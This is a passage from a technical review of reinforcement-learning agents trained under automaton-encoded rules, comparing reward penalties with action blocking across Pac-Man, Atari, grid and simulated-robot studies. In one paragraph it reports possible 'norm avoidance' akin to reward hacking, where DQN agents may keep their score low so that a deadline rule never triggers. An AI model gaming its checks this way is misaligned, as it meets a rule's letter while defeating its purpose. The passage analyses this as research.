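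If every episode is certain to end, the designer can avoid these effects by setting γ to 1, which the 2025 definitions allow. The discounted count then equals the plain count. However, the task reward also loses its discount, so delivering the goods late earns as much reward as delivering them early unless the designer adds a penalty for each step.

### Violations before convergence

Neufeld and colleagues stopped training the merchant without rules after 3,000 episodes, when the learning curve had been flat for some time. In the 2024 paper, they trained each agent with rules for 5,000 episodes. In the 2025 paper, they used 5,000 episodes for most cases and 10,000 for the case with conflicting rules. They present their results mainly as pictures of the route a trained merchant takes, and they don't report in either paper how many violations occurred during training.

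The 2025 paper includes learning curves for one experiment, a new run of the case in which the merchant should stay out of danger zones and unload its goods if bandits attack. The computed penalties are 2.9 for the danger rule and 67.7 for the unloading rule. Neufeld and colleagues plot the task reward and each rule's penalties separately, averaged over 50 episodes.

Separate penalty curves are more informative than the reward curves in the 2019 experiments. Every violation of a given rule carries the same penalty, so dividing the average penalty per episode by the penalty for one violation gives the average number of violations per episode. For example, if the danger penalties averaged 29 per episode, the merchant would be spending an average of ten steps per episode in danger zones. If that lasted for the first 500 episodes, the agent would commit 5,000 violations before learning to do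 better.

The danger curve stays above zero however long training lasts, because the researchers again forced the merchant through one danger zone. The unloading curve can reach zero, but averaging makes rare violations hard to see. If the merchant fails to unload once in 50 episodes, the average changes by only 67.7/50, or about 1.4 points.

There are no such curves for the conflict between the sundown rule and the danger rule, and they would be harder to interpret. The number of danger violations per episode can rise as the merchant learns, because an untrained merchant may never get far enough from home to enter a danger zone, while a fully trained merchant enters one on every trip. Even a merchant that followed the best policy from the start would commit at least 10,000 violations in 10,000 episodes. To count the violations that were mistakes, a designer would have to record the route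 as well as the penalties and check whether the merchant could have reached the market in time without each violation.

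## Pac-Man with deep networks: violations that remain after training

A table with a separate estimate for every product state and action is practical for the merchant's small map, but not for a Pac-Man maze. The maze in Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 study measures only 5 by 18 squares, but each of its 55 food pellets can be present or eaten, which alone allows up to 2⁵⁵ combinations, about 36 quadrillion. The researchers therefore attached normative restraining bolts to agents that learn with neural networks, and counted how often the trained agents still broke the rules.

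Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point at every step. Two ghosts wander at random, and being caught by one ends the game with a loss of 500. Eating either of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795, for clearing the maze in 55 steps and eating both ghosts after each power pellet.

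The simplest rule, *vegan*, forbids eating ghosts. *Vegetarian* adds permission to eat the blue ghost, so only the orange one is off limits. *Hungry* requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. It conflicts with *vegan* and has priority where both apply. Another rule requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

### A network in place of the table

Eighty-three of the network's inputs describe the game, including the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food. The others give the automaton states in "one-hot" form, with one input per state, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. The merchant's ore automaton would add three inputs, set to (1, 0, 0) in *free*, (0, 1, 0) in *bound* and (0, 0, 1) in *broken*. Five rules with three states each would multiply the size of a table by 243, but would add only 15 inputs to a network.

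In some experiments, the researchers replaced the 83 features with the screen image, shrunk and converted to greyscale. They supplied two successive frames so that the network could detect movement. Convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, turned the frames into a list of features. The automaton states entered the network after these layers.

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent acts epsilon-greedily and stores its experiences in a replay memory. At regular intervals it draws a random batch from this memory, computes the Q-learning target for each experience, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Random draws keep the network from training on long runs of nearly identical situations. DQN also computes the targets with an older copy of the network, so they do not shift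 with every weight update.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws its next action from these probabilities, so it explores without a separate ε. A second output, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than this estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO also limits how far one round of training can change the policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a probability of 10% above 12% in a single round brings no further gain in the training objective.

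### Where the convergence theorems stop

Watkins and Dayan's theorem for Q-learning assumes that correcting one entry in the table doesn't change the others. In a network, all states share the same weights, so a penalty received beside one ghost also changes the estimates for similar situations. Sharing weights makes learning possible in a game with so many states, but it can also make errors grow.

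Suppose that a network with a single weight w values one state at w and the next state at 2w. The true value of both is 0, and the move between them brings no reward. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, correcting the first state changes the weight to

w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The correction moves the target further than it moves the estimate. After 100 such corrections, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. If the agent corrected the second state equally often, and the game ended there without reward, each correction to the second state would multiply w by 0.6, and w would shrink toward zero.

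This kind of divergence requires three conditions, all present in DQN: shared weights, targets based on the agent's own estimates, and data from a different policy than the one being learned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 1995 example in which the weights grow without bound, and notes that the combination later became known as the "deadly triad". *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) presents a provably stable variant of Q-learning for simpler, linear approximation, but its guarantee holds only up to an approximation error that more training data cannot remove.

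*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhang and colleagues that DQN converges, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the size of the replay memory. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true Q-values exactly. A designer could check this assumption for Pac-Man only by already knowing those values.

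The Q-learning theorem does not cover PPO. PPO improves its policy in small steps, so it can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better. Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 guarantees on minimising violations apply to optimal policies, and neither algorithm is guaranteed to approach an optimal policy on Pac-Man, even in the limit.

### Violations per game

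The researchers first compared training budgets of up to 20 million steps, using hand-picked penalties. They chose budgets of 2.5 to 20 million steps, depending on the rules and the algorithm, and then searched for better penalties. They then trained 20 new policies for each setting and tested each one on 10,000 games. Training new policies avoids the bias of reporting only the luckiest results from the search.

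The table shows the average number of violations per game. The columns without a bolt show the same average for agents that had never been penalised.

| Rules in force | What counts as a violation | DQN, no bolt | DQN with bolt | PPO, no bolt | PPO with bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | eating a ghost | 3.71 | 0.0089 | 3.64 | 0.0048 |
| vegetarian | eating the orange ghost | 1.85 | 0.053 | 1.82 | 0.024 |
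| hungry | no ghost before 100 points | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.056 |
| hungry and vegan | no ghost before 100 points | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.036 |
| hungry and vegan | eating a ghost | 3.71 | 0.093 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| hungry, vegan and stopping | no ghost before 100 points | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.033 |
| hungry, vegan and stopping | eating a ghost | 3.71 | 0.86 | 3.64 | 1.10 |

Under the *vegan* rule, PPO's 0.0048 violations per game amount to about 48 in 10,000 games, compared with more than 36,000 without the bolt. A game can include up to four violations, so these 48 occurred in between 12 and 48 games. The average score fell from about 1,500 to 839, but most of that loss is unavoidable because an agent that follows the rule gives up the 800 points for ghosts and can score at most 995. The agents won slightly more often with the bolt than without it.

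These results are strong for the field. With two rival methods, which correct an agent's choices by planning in a simplified model of the game, agents still broke the same rule 0.06 and 0.19 times per game. The agents with bolts trained for more steps but didn't need such a model.

Under *vegetarian*, PPO ate fewer forbidden ghosts than DQN, but it also ate far fewer permitted ones. Its agents ate the permitted blue ghost 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 times for DQN. Relative to permitted ghosts, PPO broke the rule slightly more often, eating one forbidden ghost for every 31 permitted ones, while DQN ate one for every 36. The researchers suspect that PPO had more trouble using its input features to tell the two ghosts apart.

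Pac-Man may also be a favourable case. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested safe learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. One method, PPO with safety costs subtracted from the reward, applies penalties the way a bolt does, but without an automaton. After 500 million steps, it was within the allowed cost on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

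### Conflict, chance and unfinished learning

An agent under both *hungry* and *vegan* has to break one of them in any game where it reaches 100 points. Under the priority order, its best option is to eat exactly one ghost by the deadline. In 10,000 games, the PPO agents missed the deadline about 362 times and ate about 10,319 ghosts. Up to 9,638 of those ghosts were needed to meet the deadline, so the conflict between the constraints accounts for about nine in ten violations. The other violations were mistakes. The agents ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games and ate a ghost after missing the deadline in 1.6%.

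DQN committed about half as many violations as PPO, about 0.50 per game against 1.07, but performed far worse. It broke the higher-priority rule in about 41% of games, compared with about 4% for PPO, and won only 18% of games. Its agents ate a ghost in at most 9% of games, so in at least half of all games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. This is possible only if the score stayed below 100 throughout the game. The automaton for *hungry* counts such games as fully compliant because it registers a violation only when the score reaches 100.

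*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that agents trained on norms are prone to "norm avoidance", and compares this to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. The DQN agents may have learned to keep their score down because both rules start to reduce their reward at higher scores. The averages are also consistent with the agents just having played badly.

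The comparison also puts DQN at a disadvantage because the search had chosen these penalties using PPO agents. When the researchers added the stopping rule and searched again, DQN missed the deadline in 12% of games and won 77%. An extra rule does not make it easier to catch a ghost in time, so the 41% probably reflects unsuitable penalties or poor training runs more than a fixed limit of DQN.

With *hungry* alone there is no conflict, but chance can still make it impossible for Pac-Man to win without missing the deadline. Pac-Man can catch a ghost only while it is scared, and the ghosts may wander out of reach until both power pellets are used up. In the table, PPO missed the deadline in 5.6% of games under *hungry* alone but in only 3.3% under three rules, where it also won more often. Chance therefore forces a miss in at most about 3.3% of games, so at least two fifths of PPO's misses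 under *hungry* alone were avoidable, as were at least 70% of DQN's.

An agent can always obey *vegan* by avoiding power pellets, since it then never meets a scared ghost. Eating a ghost is not worthwhile in itself, because it earns 200 points and the search set the penalty at 1,637. But risking a violation can still be reasonable. If an ordinary ghost is about to catch Pac-Man beside a power pellet, eating the pellet avoids a loss of 500 points and preserves the chance to win another 500. A violation would lose 1,437 points, net of the points for the ghost. Ignoring discounting and assuming Pac-Man would go on to win, eating the pellet is worth the risk if the chance of then touching a scared ghost is below about 70%.

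A higher penalty would discourage such gambles. During the search, however, violations levelled off as the penalty rose, at a point the researchers consider nearly optimal. This suggests that most of the remaining violations of *vegan* are errors in what the agents learned, although the published figures do not separate these errors from gambles.

### Twenty policies behind one average

The figures above are averages over 20 policies, but a designer would deploy only one. PPO's average of 0.0048 violations per game would be the same if every policy committed 48 violations in 10,000 games or if 19 committed none and the last committed 960, almost one for every ten games. Neufeld and colleagues do not give the spread between policies in their main table.

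DQN agents trained on images under *hungry* missed the deadline in 13.9% of games on average, and the best policy missed it in 7.4%. The average agent won 65% of games and the best won 86%. Each policy played 10,000 games, so luck in the test games could account for a difference of well under one percentage point, and the policies themselves must differ. Under *vegan*, the image-trained agents committed only about nine violations in 10,000 games. When *hungry* and *vegan* conflicted, training on images did not produce policies that played well, and the researchers left those results out.

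Differences of this size are common in deep reinforcement learning. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 PPO agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed between runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the runs failed, and these fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. They also trained 100 DQN agents on each of five Atari games. Near the end of training, agents at the 95th percentile scored about four times as much as those at the 5th, averaged over the games. These experiments measured reward, so they do not show that violations vary as much, but violations may do so because an agent learns about a bolt's penalties through the same reward.

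If 5% of training runs produced a policy that often broke the rule, a batch of 20 would contain no such policy 36% of the time. The designer can instead test the policy to be deployed. If it commits no violations in 10,000 test games, the reasoning used for the levers gives 95% confidence that it breaks the rule in fewer than about 3 games in 10,000, as long as the real games resemble the test games. Training several policies and picking the best is therefore a sensible precaution, but it requires more training.

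### What the penalty search costs

Calculating the merchant's penalties took up to 256 GB of memory for two rules, so for Pac-Man the researchers searched by trial and error instead. In each trial, a program chose penalties between 50 and 5,000, and the researchers trained five policies with those penalties and tested each on 1,000 games. They ran 100 trials for each set of rules.

The program also compared the trials by a single number. Neufeld and colleagues took the average score as a share of the maximum and added, for each rule, the share of possible violations that the agents avoided, multiplied by a weight. When *hungry* and *vegetarian* applied together, their weights were 100 and 10. A game allows only one violation of *hungry* but two of *vegetarian*, so missing one deadline counted as much as eating 20 forbidden ghosts.

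The researchers found that moving closer to a strict priority order brought only marginal gains on *hungry* but many more violations of *vegetarian*. The designers therefore accepted some of the violations in the final policies when they chose the weights.

Running a hundred trials for each of five policies takes 500 training runs. The researchers report that a run of 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, and the last column is calculated from this figure.

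| Rules | Steps per policy | Steps for 500 policies | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | 2.5 million | 1.25 billion | 13 days |
| vegetarian | 10 million | 5 billion | 52 days |
| hungry | 10 million | 5 billion | 52 days |
| each of the three combinations with *hungry* | 20 million | 10 billion | 104 days |

The total for all six sets of rules is 41.25 billion steps, which would take well over a year on a single core, although the runs within a trial can happen in parallel. Even for *vegan*, the search used 500 times as much experience as training one final policy.

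Five policies per trial is also a small sample for judging a set of penalties. If 30% of runs failed, as on the pendulum task, all five would succeed in 17% of trials and at least three would fail in another 16%. A good set of penalties could then look worse than a poor one. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a final result was about ±22% of the mean, averaged over their tasks and methods. In the Pac-Man study, a second set of penalties for *hungry* and *vegetarian* reduced DQN's missed deadlines from 17% to 8% of games. It also reduced the number of orange ghosts eaten from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, but lowered the score by about 40 points.

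The paper does not report how many violations the agents committed during training, either for the final policies or for the search. All its figures come from test games.

The scores imply a rough minimum for the number of *vegan* violations during the search. Clearing the maze without eating ghosts is worth 1,050 points before the deduction for steps. The DQN agents won 93% of their games and averaged 869 points, which implies games of about 100 steps. At that length, the 1.25 billion steps of the search would amount to about 12.5 million games. If every agent had broken the rule only as often as the final policies did, 0.0089 times per game, there would have been about 110,000 violations.

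The real number is almost certainly much higher. The agents started with no knowledge of the rule and explored throughout training. To find out which penalties were high enough, the search also had to include some that were too low. Its range included penalties below 200, at which eating a ghost still gives a net reward. A single trial with a penalty of 100 covers about 125,000 games. If its agents ate three ghosts per game, that trial alone would add about 375,000 violations.

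The *vegan* search is practical to repeat in a simulator, but the researchers searched again for every new combination of rules, because a penalty that works for one rule alone may be wrong when another rule conflicts with it. They expect the method to scale to larger rule sets with perhaps a modest increase in trials. Even at 100 trials, each revision of the rules would require another 500 training runs.

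## Experiments that count violations during training: penalties against blocked actions

The Pac-Man results come from agents that had finished learning. A designer who trains a robot among people also needs to know how many violations happen during training, and how many another method would have prevented. A useful comparison is an agent that learns under the same rule but cannot break it, because a program removes forbidden actions before the agent can choose them. Several researchers have built such agents, but most of their published figures also come from tests after training.

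### One automaton, two ways to enforce it

In *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) used the same automata to penalise actions and to block them. Their DQN agents played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One rule forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. Its automaton counts consecutive moves, enters its violation state on the fourth, and then resets.

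Suppose the agent has just moved left three times and its estimates favour moving left again. With a penalty, the agent makes the move and then loses reward. With a block, a program checks the move against the automaton before it is executed in the game. Because moving left would lead to the violation state, the program rejects it and checks the agent's next-best actions in turn until it finds one that the rule allows.

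Blocking an action requires a correct label before the step, while a penalty requires one only afterward. Labeling in advance is easy if the rule concerns the agent's own actions, because the action is the label. It is also easy for a Breakout rule against leaving the paddle too far from the ball, since the screen and the chosen action are known before the step. Keeping the merchant out of the danger zone would also require knowing where each move leads.

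The table shows violations per 100 steps and average scores, both from test games. It uses the settings that produced the fewest violations for agents with a penalty, and the settings that produced the highest score for agents with a block.

| Game and forbidden behaviour | Violations, no rule | Violations, penalty | Violations, block in training only | Score, no rule | Score, penalty | Score, block throughout |
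|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, same direction four times | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.092 | 272 | 297 | 302 |
| Breakout, left-right-left-right | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.0073 | 272 | 264 | 295 |
| Breakout, paddle far from ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0.11 | 272 | 315 | 218 |
| Seaquest, same direction four times | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 2,250 | 1,859 | 1,927 |
| Seaquest, moving back and forth | 1.61 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 2,250 | 1,609 | 2,285 |
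| Space Invaders, same direction four times | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 605 | 599 | 587 |
| Space Invaders, left-right-left-right | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.008 | 605 | 595 | 627 |

There were no violations when forbidden actions were blocked. We can estimate how many violations per game remain with the penalty by dividing the average score by the average reward per step, which gives the approximate length of a game. For the rule against repeating a direction, the penalty leaves about 9 violations per game in Breakout, 66 in Seaquest and 51 in Space Invaders, compared with about 264, 228 and 106 without the rule.

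The penalties were small, between 0.001 and 0.01 per violation, while a brick in Breakout is worth at least one point. An agent could therefore gain by breaking the rule many times to hit one more brick, so some of these violations may not be mistakes. Quint and colleagues found that the largest penalty they tried generally reduced violations the most.

The block did not consistently lower the score. The clearest drop was on the paddle rule, from 272 to 218, and the researchers say their ten-pixel limit was too restrictive. Small differences in score mean little, however. Another Space Invaders rule, about dodging bullets, was broken 0.00 times per 100 steps even without enforcement, so there were almost no actions to block. Yet agents trained with that block and tested without it scored 734, compared with 605 for agents without a rule, so chance or the choice of settings must also affect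 the scores.

Blocking actions during training does not reliably teach an agent to avoid them. When the researchers removed the block for testing, the Space Invaders agents repeated a direction more often than agents trained without the rule. A likely reason is that a blocked agent never experiences the forbidden action in that situation, so its estimate of the action's value is a guess based on similar cases.

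### What test games cannot reveal about training

While the block is on, the number of training violations is zero by construction. The number under the penalty cannot be estimated from the test games, even roughly. Breakout has four actions, and an agent choosing among them at random would move in the same direction four times in a row about 0.6 times per 100 steps. A trained agent without the rule does so 13.59 times per 100 steps, because long movements help it reach the ball. Violations of this rule may therefore increase as the agent learns to play, whereas on the cliff grid they decrease.

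Quint and colleagues report the cost accumulated over all of training for Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They used PPO with a penalty weight that adjusts automatically when costs exceed a limit, and compared agents that received the automaton state as an input with agents that did not. The input reduced the accumulated cost, often by a factor of between almost two and ten. At the start of training, however, agents with the input generally did worse, because the network was still learning to represent the automaton state.

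Another set of Atari experiments, with weaker players and a penalty of 10, shows that giving agents the automaton state as an input can greatly reduce violations after training. The researchers trained ten agents for each setting. In Space Invaders, agents without the rule repeated a direction 99 times per game. A penalty alone reduced this to 17, and a penalty with the automaton state reduced it to 0.64. The average score was almost the same as without the rule. Without the automaton state, an agent cannot tell whether it has moved left once or three times, so it has trouble learning what caused the penalty.

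The agent can also receive part of the penalty before a violation. In one variant, the program records how often each automaton state has been followed by a violation in the same episode. Suppose a violation has followed 20% of visits to "two moves left" and 60% of visits to "three moves left". With a penalty of 10 and almost no discounting, the third move left reduces the reward by about 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4. The agent gets this early signal only after it has broken the rule often enough for the program to estimate the percentages.

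### Supervised Q-learning

*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) builds action blocking into tabular Q-learning. The agent moves around a grid, picks up three items in a fixed order and brings them back to the start. It is not allowed to make a U-turn, which the paper defines as two left turns or two right turns in a row.

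Before every move, the program removes the actions that would take the automaton to a forbidden state. The agent then chooses epsilon-greedily from the rest, so even its random moves obey the rule. After the move, the program updates the automaton, and the agent updates its Q-value as usual.

The maximum in the Q-learning formula must also leave out the forbidden actions. All rewards in this task are negative, so if the table starts at zero, a forbidden action keeps its estimate of zero and looks better than any permitted one. Suppose the agent turns left, for a reward of −1, and the best permitted action afterwards is worth −30. With γ = 0.9, the correct target for the turn is −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28. If the maximum included a forbidden second left turn, with its estimate of zero, the target would be −1.

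The designer needs to know the automaton and how each action changes its state, but not how the actions change the world. But some events are outside the agent's control. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a factory robot must deliver each item to a buffer within five steps of picking it up. The buffer holds only one item, and a second robot empties it. If the second robot breaks down while the buffer is full and the first is carrying an item, the first may be unable to deliver in time without breaking another rule.

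No program can guarantee a rule like this just by removing the robot's actions. Removing actions can guarantee a rule exactly when, after every permitted sequence of events, any event outside the agent's control leads to another permitted sequence. This condition comes from a theorem in supervisory control, the branch of engineering where the method originated. If a rule doesn't meet the condition, the designer can replace it with a stricter one. Under the stricter rule in the factory, the first robot would not pick up an item until the buffer was empty, so it would spend more time waiting.

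Raman and colleagues trained their agent for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps, while ε fell from 0.25 to 0.019. At the end of training, the agent completed the task in around 95% of episodes with exploration on and in every episode with exploration off. They don't say how many times they repeated the training.

The experiment blocks U-turns and penalizes picking up items in the wrong order. An agent that picks up an item out of order loses 20 points at every later step and can no longer complete the task. About 500 of the last 10,000 training episodes ended without completing the task. None of them can have included a U-turn, but some or all may have included a pick-up in the wrong order. Any others would have run out of time without one, and the published curve does not separate the two cases.

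### When blocking still allows convergence

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows that removing actions is compatible with this requirement if the agent can still try every action in every state by some permitted route.

In his example, an agent crosses a 4 by 4 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right and may not move right twice in a row. If it moves right from the start, it cannot move right again from that cell, but it can if it reaches the cell by going down, right and up. Every action in every cell is allowed by some route, so the agent can learn all the Q-values without breaking the rule.

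Another rule allows a move to the right only directly after a move down. No move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there, and the condition fails. The agent cannot learn the value of actions it never tries, but it may still find a good route. Going down, right, down, right, down and right obeys the rule and takes six moves, which is the minimum even without the rule.

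A designer can test the condition before training only if the environment is known and deterministic, which Chen acknowledges as the main limit on the result. The optimal policy that his method preserves is also optimal for the task without the rule. On the 4 by 4 grid, an agent could learn that moving right three times and then down three times is as good as any other route, and take that route once the block is removed. The designer therefore has to keep the block in place after training if the rule still applies. Supervised Q-learning instead learns the values of permitted behaviour, because it leaves forbidden actions out of the update.

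### Limiting exploration by estimated risk

If a rule concerns places instead of actions, the program has to predict where an action will lead. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the agent has a rough model of its own movements and can see the labels of nearby states. The program uses both to estimate the risk of each action and removes the riskiest ones.

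The calculation starts by giving every visible safe state a value of 1 and every unsafe state a value of 0. It then works backwards for H steps, always assuming that the agent will choose the worst available action:

u(x) = min over actions a of Σ P(x, a, x′) u′(x′)

Here P is the agent's current belief about where an action leads, and u′ is the value from the previous round of the calculation. The final u(x) is the lowest probability of staying safe for H steps from x. The estimated risk of taking action a in state s is

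U(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s, a, s′) u(s′)

Suppose three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, and C is unsafe. The agent is in A and can stay or move east. It believes that staying always works and that moving east works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it in A.

| Action in A | Estimated risk, H = 2 | Estimated risk, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 81% | 0% |
| east | 97% | 81% |

Moving east from A can only lead to B or back to A, both of which are safe. The estimates are high because they assume that the agent will then keep heading for C. With the 82% limit that Hasanbeig and colleagues used in their grid experiment, the program blocks "east" when looking two steps ahead but allows it when looking one step ahead.

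When a state is new, the program looks as far ahead as the agent can see and permits only the action with the lowest estimated risk. As the agent visits the state more often, the program looks less far ahead and permits more actions. The agent updates its beliefs by counting where its actions have led. Among the permitted actions, it chooses the one with the highest Q-value after subtracting an amount proportional to its risk.

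The first experiment uses a slippery 20 by 20 grid, where the agent has to cross a bridge between unsafe areas to reach its target. A move works as intended 85% of the time, and otherwise takes the agent to a random cell nearby or leaves it in place. At the start, the agent wrongly believes that its moves always work. In the second experiment, Pac-Man has to collect two pieces of food while four ghosts chase it.

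| Experiment | Training episodes counted | Ended in a violation, no limits | Ended in a violation, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pac-Man | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

These figures come from training. In Pac-Man, the agent committed about 10,500 violations without limits and 2,150 with them. On the grid, the agent also learned faster with the limits, converging after 170 episodes instead of 500, because it spent less time on episodes that ended early. Pac-Man took longer routes to win with the limits on.

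The comparison does not show what a penalty would have achieved. The agent without limits receives a positive reward for progress on the task and nothing for any other step, so a violation only ends the episode. If its estimates start at zero, a fatal move leaves them there, and the agent learns nothing from it. With a penalty, a single violation would have lowered the estimate. An agent with a restraining bolt and a suitable penalty would probably have committed fewer violations than the agent without limits, but almost certainly still some.

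The zero on the grid may also depend on the map. If a slip is equally likely to move the agent to any of the four adjacent cells or leave it in place, each step beside one unsafe cell has a 3% chance of ending in that cell. If each crossing included just one such step, the chance of 170 crossings without an accident would be 0.97¹⁷⁰, or about 0.6%. The agent must have been very lucky or had enough room on the bridge to stay away from the edges.

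Hasanbeig and colleagues do not give the number of runs, but the 36.48% figure cannot be a count from a single run of 500 episodes, because 36.48% of 500 is 182.4. They also write that Pac-Man needed 80,000 episodes for its first win without limits, but their table lists success in 47% of 20,000 episodes, so the two results cannot come from the same training runs.

The method requires more prior knowledge than a penalty does. The agent must correctly detect unsafe states before it reaches them, and its beliefs about its own movements must be good enough for the first few steps. The limit on risk can also rule out the best policy. For example, the agent may learn a long, safe route even when a short, dangerous one would bring more reward.

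### Learning which actions are unsafe

If a designer has no model of the environment, the agent can learn to predict danger. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains one network to estimate reward and another to estimate safety. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those the safety network predicts to be safe.

The automaton determines what counts as safe at each stage of the task. A program finds the transitions after which the task can no longer succeed and turns them into conditions to avoid. Each condition has a number, such as the distance to the edge of a forbidden region, which is positive outside the region and negative inside it. For each action, the safety network estimates the lowest value this number will reach from then on. A negative estimate predicts a violation, so the agent avoids that action.

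After each step, the training target for the safety network is

y = γ′ min(c, Q′) + (1 − γ′) c

where c is the present safety value, Q′ the estimate for the next state and action, and γ′ a discount factor for safety. Suppose the agent is now 0.5 outside the region, but the next estimate is −0.2. With γ′ = 0.5, the target is 0.15, so the present action still looks safe. With γ′ = 0.9, it is −0.13, and the action looks unsafe. Manganaris and colleagues raise γ′ towards 1 during training, so that distant dangers eventually count in full.

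The experiments tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The table shows how often the final policies reached a goal without entering a forbidden region. One rival method subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other ends the episode after a violation and uses reward shaping and the counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

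| Robot | Learned safety network | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

On two tasks without forbidden regions, the method with the penalty succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes, so its failures on tasks with forbidden regions are connected to the safety rule. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that neither competing method reliably keeps the agent out of forbidden regions. But the success rate alone does not show whether an agent entered a forbidden region or stayed so far away that it never reached the goal.

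Each of these percentages is an average over test episodes, 16 for each of five training runs of five million steps, so it does not measure violations during training. The agent is likely to commit violations early on, because the safety network must first learn which actions lead to negative values. Falling distances may give the network some warning before the agent enters a region, but an untrained network cannot reliably block anything. The theoretical guarantee covers the policy in the limit, as it does for restraining bolts.

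### What a study should log

These experiments show that blocking can reduce training violations to zero when the program has an exact model of each action's result, and can reduce them substantially when the model is only rough. They do not give a reliable number for how many violations occur during training with a penalty, because none reports counts for both penalised and blocked agents under the same rule.

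| Study | Environment and rule | Learner | Training runs | Violations while learning | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quint and colleagues | Breakout, no direction four times in a row | DQN, penalty of 10, automaton state as input | 10 | test figures only | 21 points in tests, 27 without the rule |
| Raman and colleagues | Delivery grid, no U-turns | supervised Q-learning | not stated | none, by construction | all deliveries completed with exploration off |
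| Hasanbeig and colleagues | Slippery grid, no unsafe cells | Q-learning with risk limits | not stated | 0% of episodes | 100% success during learning |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | Pac-Man, no contact with ghosts | Q-learning with risk limits | not stated | 10.77% of episodes | 89.23% success during learning |
| Manganaris and colleagues | Three simulated robots, one forbidden region | learned safety network | 5 | test figures only | 85% to 100% success in tests |

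Published learning curves usually show reward or task success instead of violations, and researchers often smooth them. Raman and colleagues average over 10,000 episodes at a time, so 100 violations in quick succession would change a plotted violation rate by only one percentage point.

A study should at least log the cumulative number of violations from the first training step, including those in runs used only to choose a penalty. It should also give the number of steps and episodes, because a method that ends an episode at each violation will have shorter episodes.

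A curve of violations per episode can show whether an agent has learned to stop breaking the rule, which the total alone cannot. Suppose one agent breaks the rule once in each of its first 100 episodes and never again, while another breaks it once in every tenth episode for 1,000 episodes. Both commit 100 violations, but only the first has learned to stop.

To find out why the second agent keeps breaking the rule, the researchers need to pause training at regular intervals and test the current policy with exploration off. Any violations that remain come from the policy itself, while those that disappear came from random actions. If the tests take place in the real world, their violations should count towards the cumulative total.

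The study should report the worst training run as well as the average. In one task used by Manganaris and colleagues, the point mass must avoid a region only until it reaches its first goal. They report a success rate of 60.0% on this task, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five runs. A standard deviation that large is possible with that mean only if three policies succeeded in every test episode and two failed in every one. A designer who trained a single policy would have had a two in five chance of getting one that failed every test episode.

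## The drinks robot: what happens when the detector is wrong

Penalties and blocks both depend on a detector, and in most cases so far a simulator has supplied the correct facts. The cocktail-party robot also learned in a simulator not to serve alcohol to minors. At a real party, the bolt would have to estimate guests' ages from a camera image, and it would sometimes be wrong.

De Giacomo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a commercial face-analysis service from Microsoft could supply this information. Their main theorem, however, assumes that automaton states are "progressed correctly", which requires correct facts. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a strong assumption, but they deliberately set the problem aside. They argue that a separate technique, such as object detection, could supply the labels, so researchers can study compliance and recognition separately.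 But the two problems are connected when an agent learns from reward, because any pattern in the detector's mistakes becomes part of the reward.

### Misses at random

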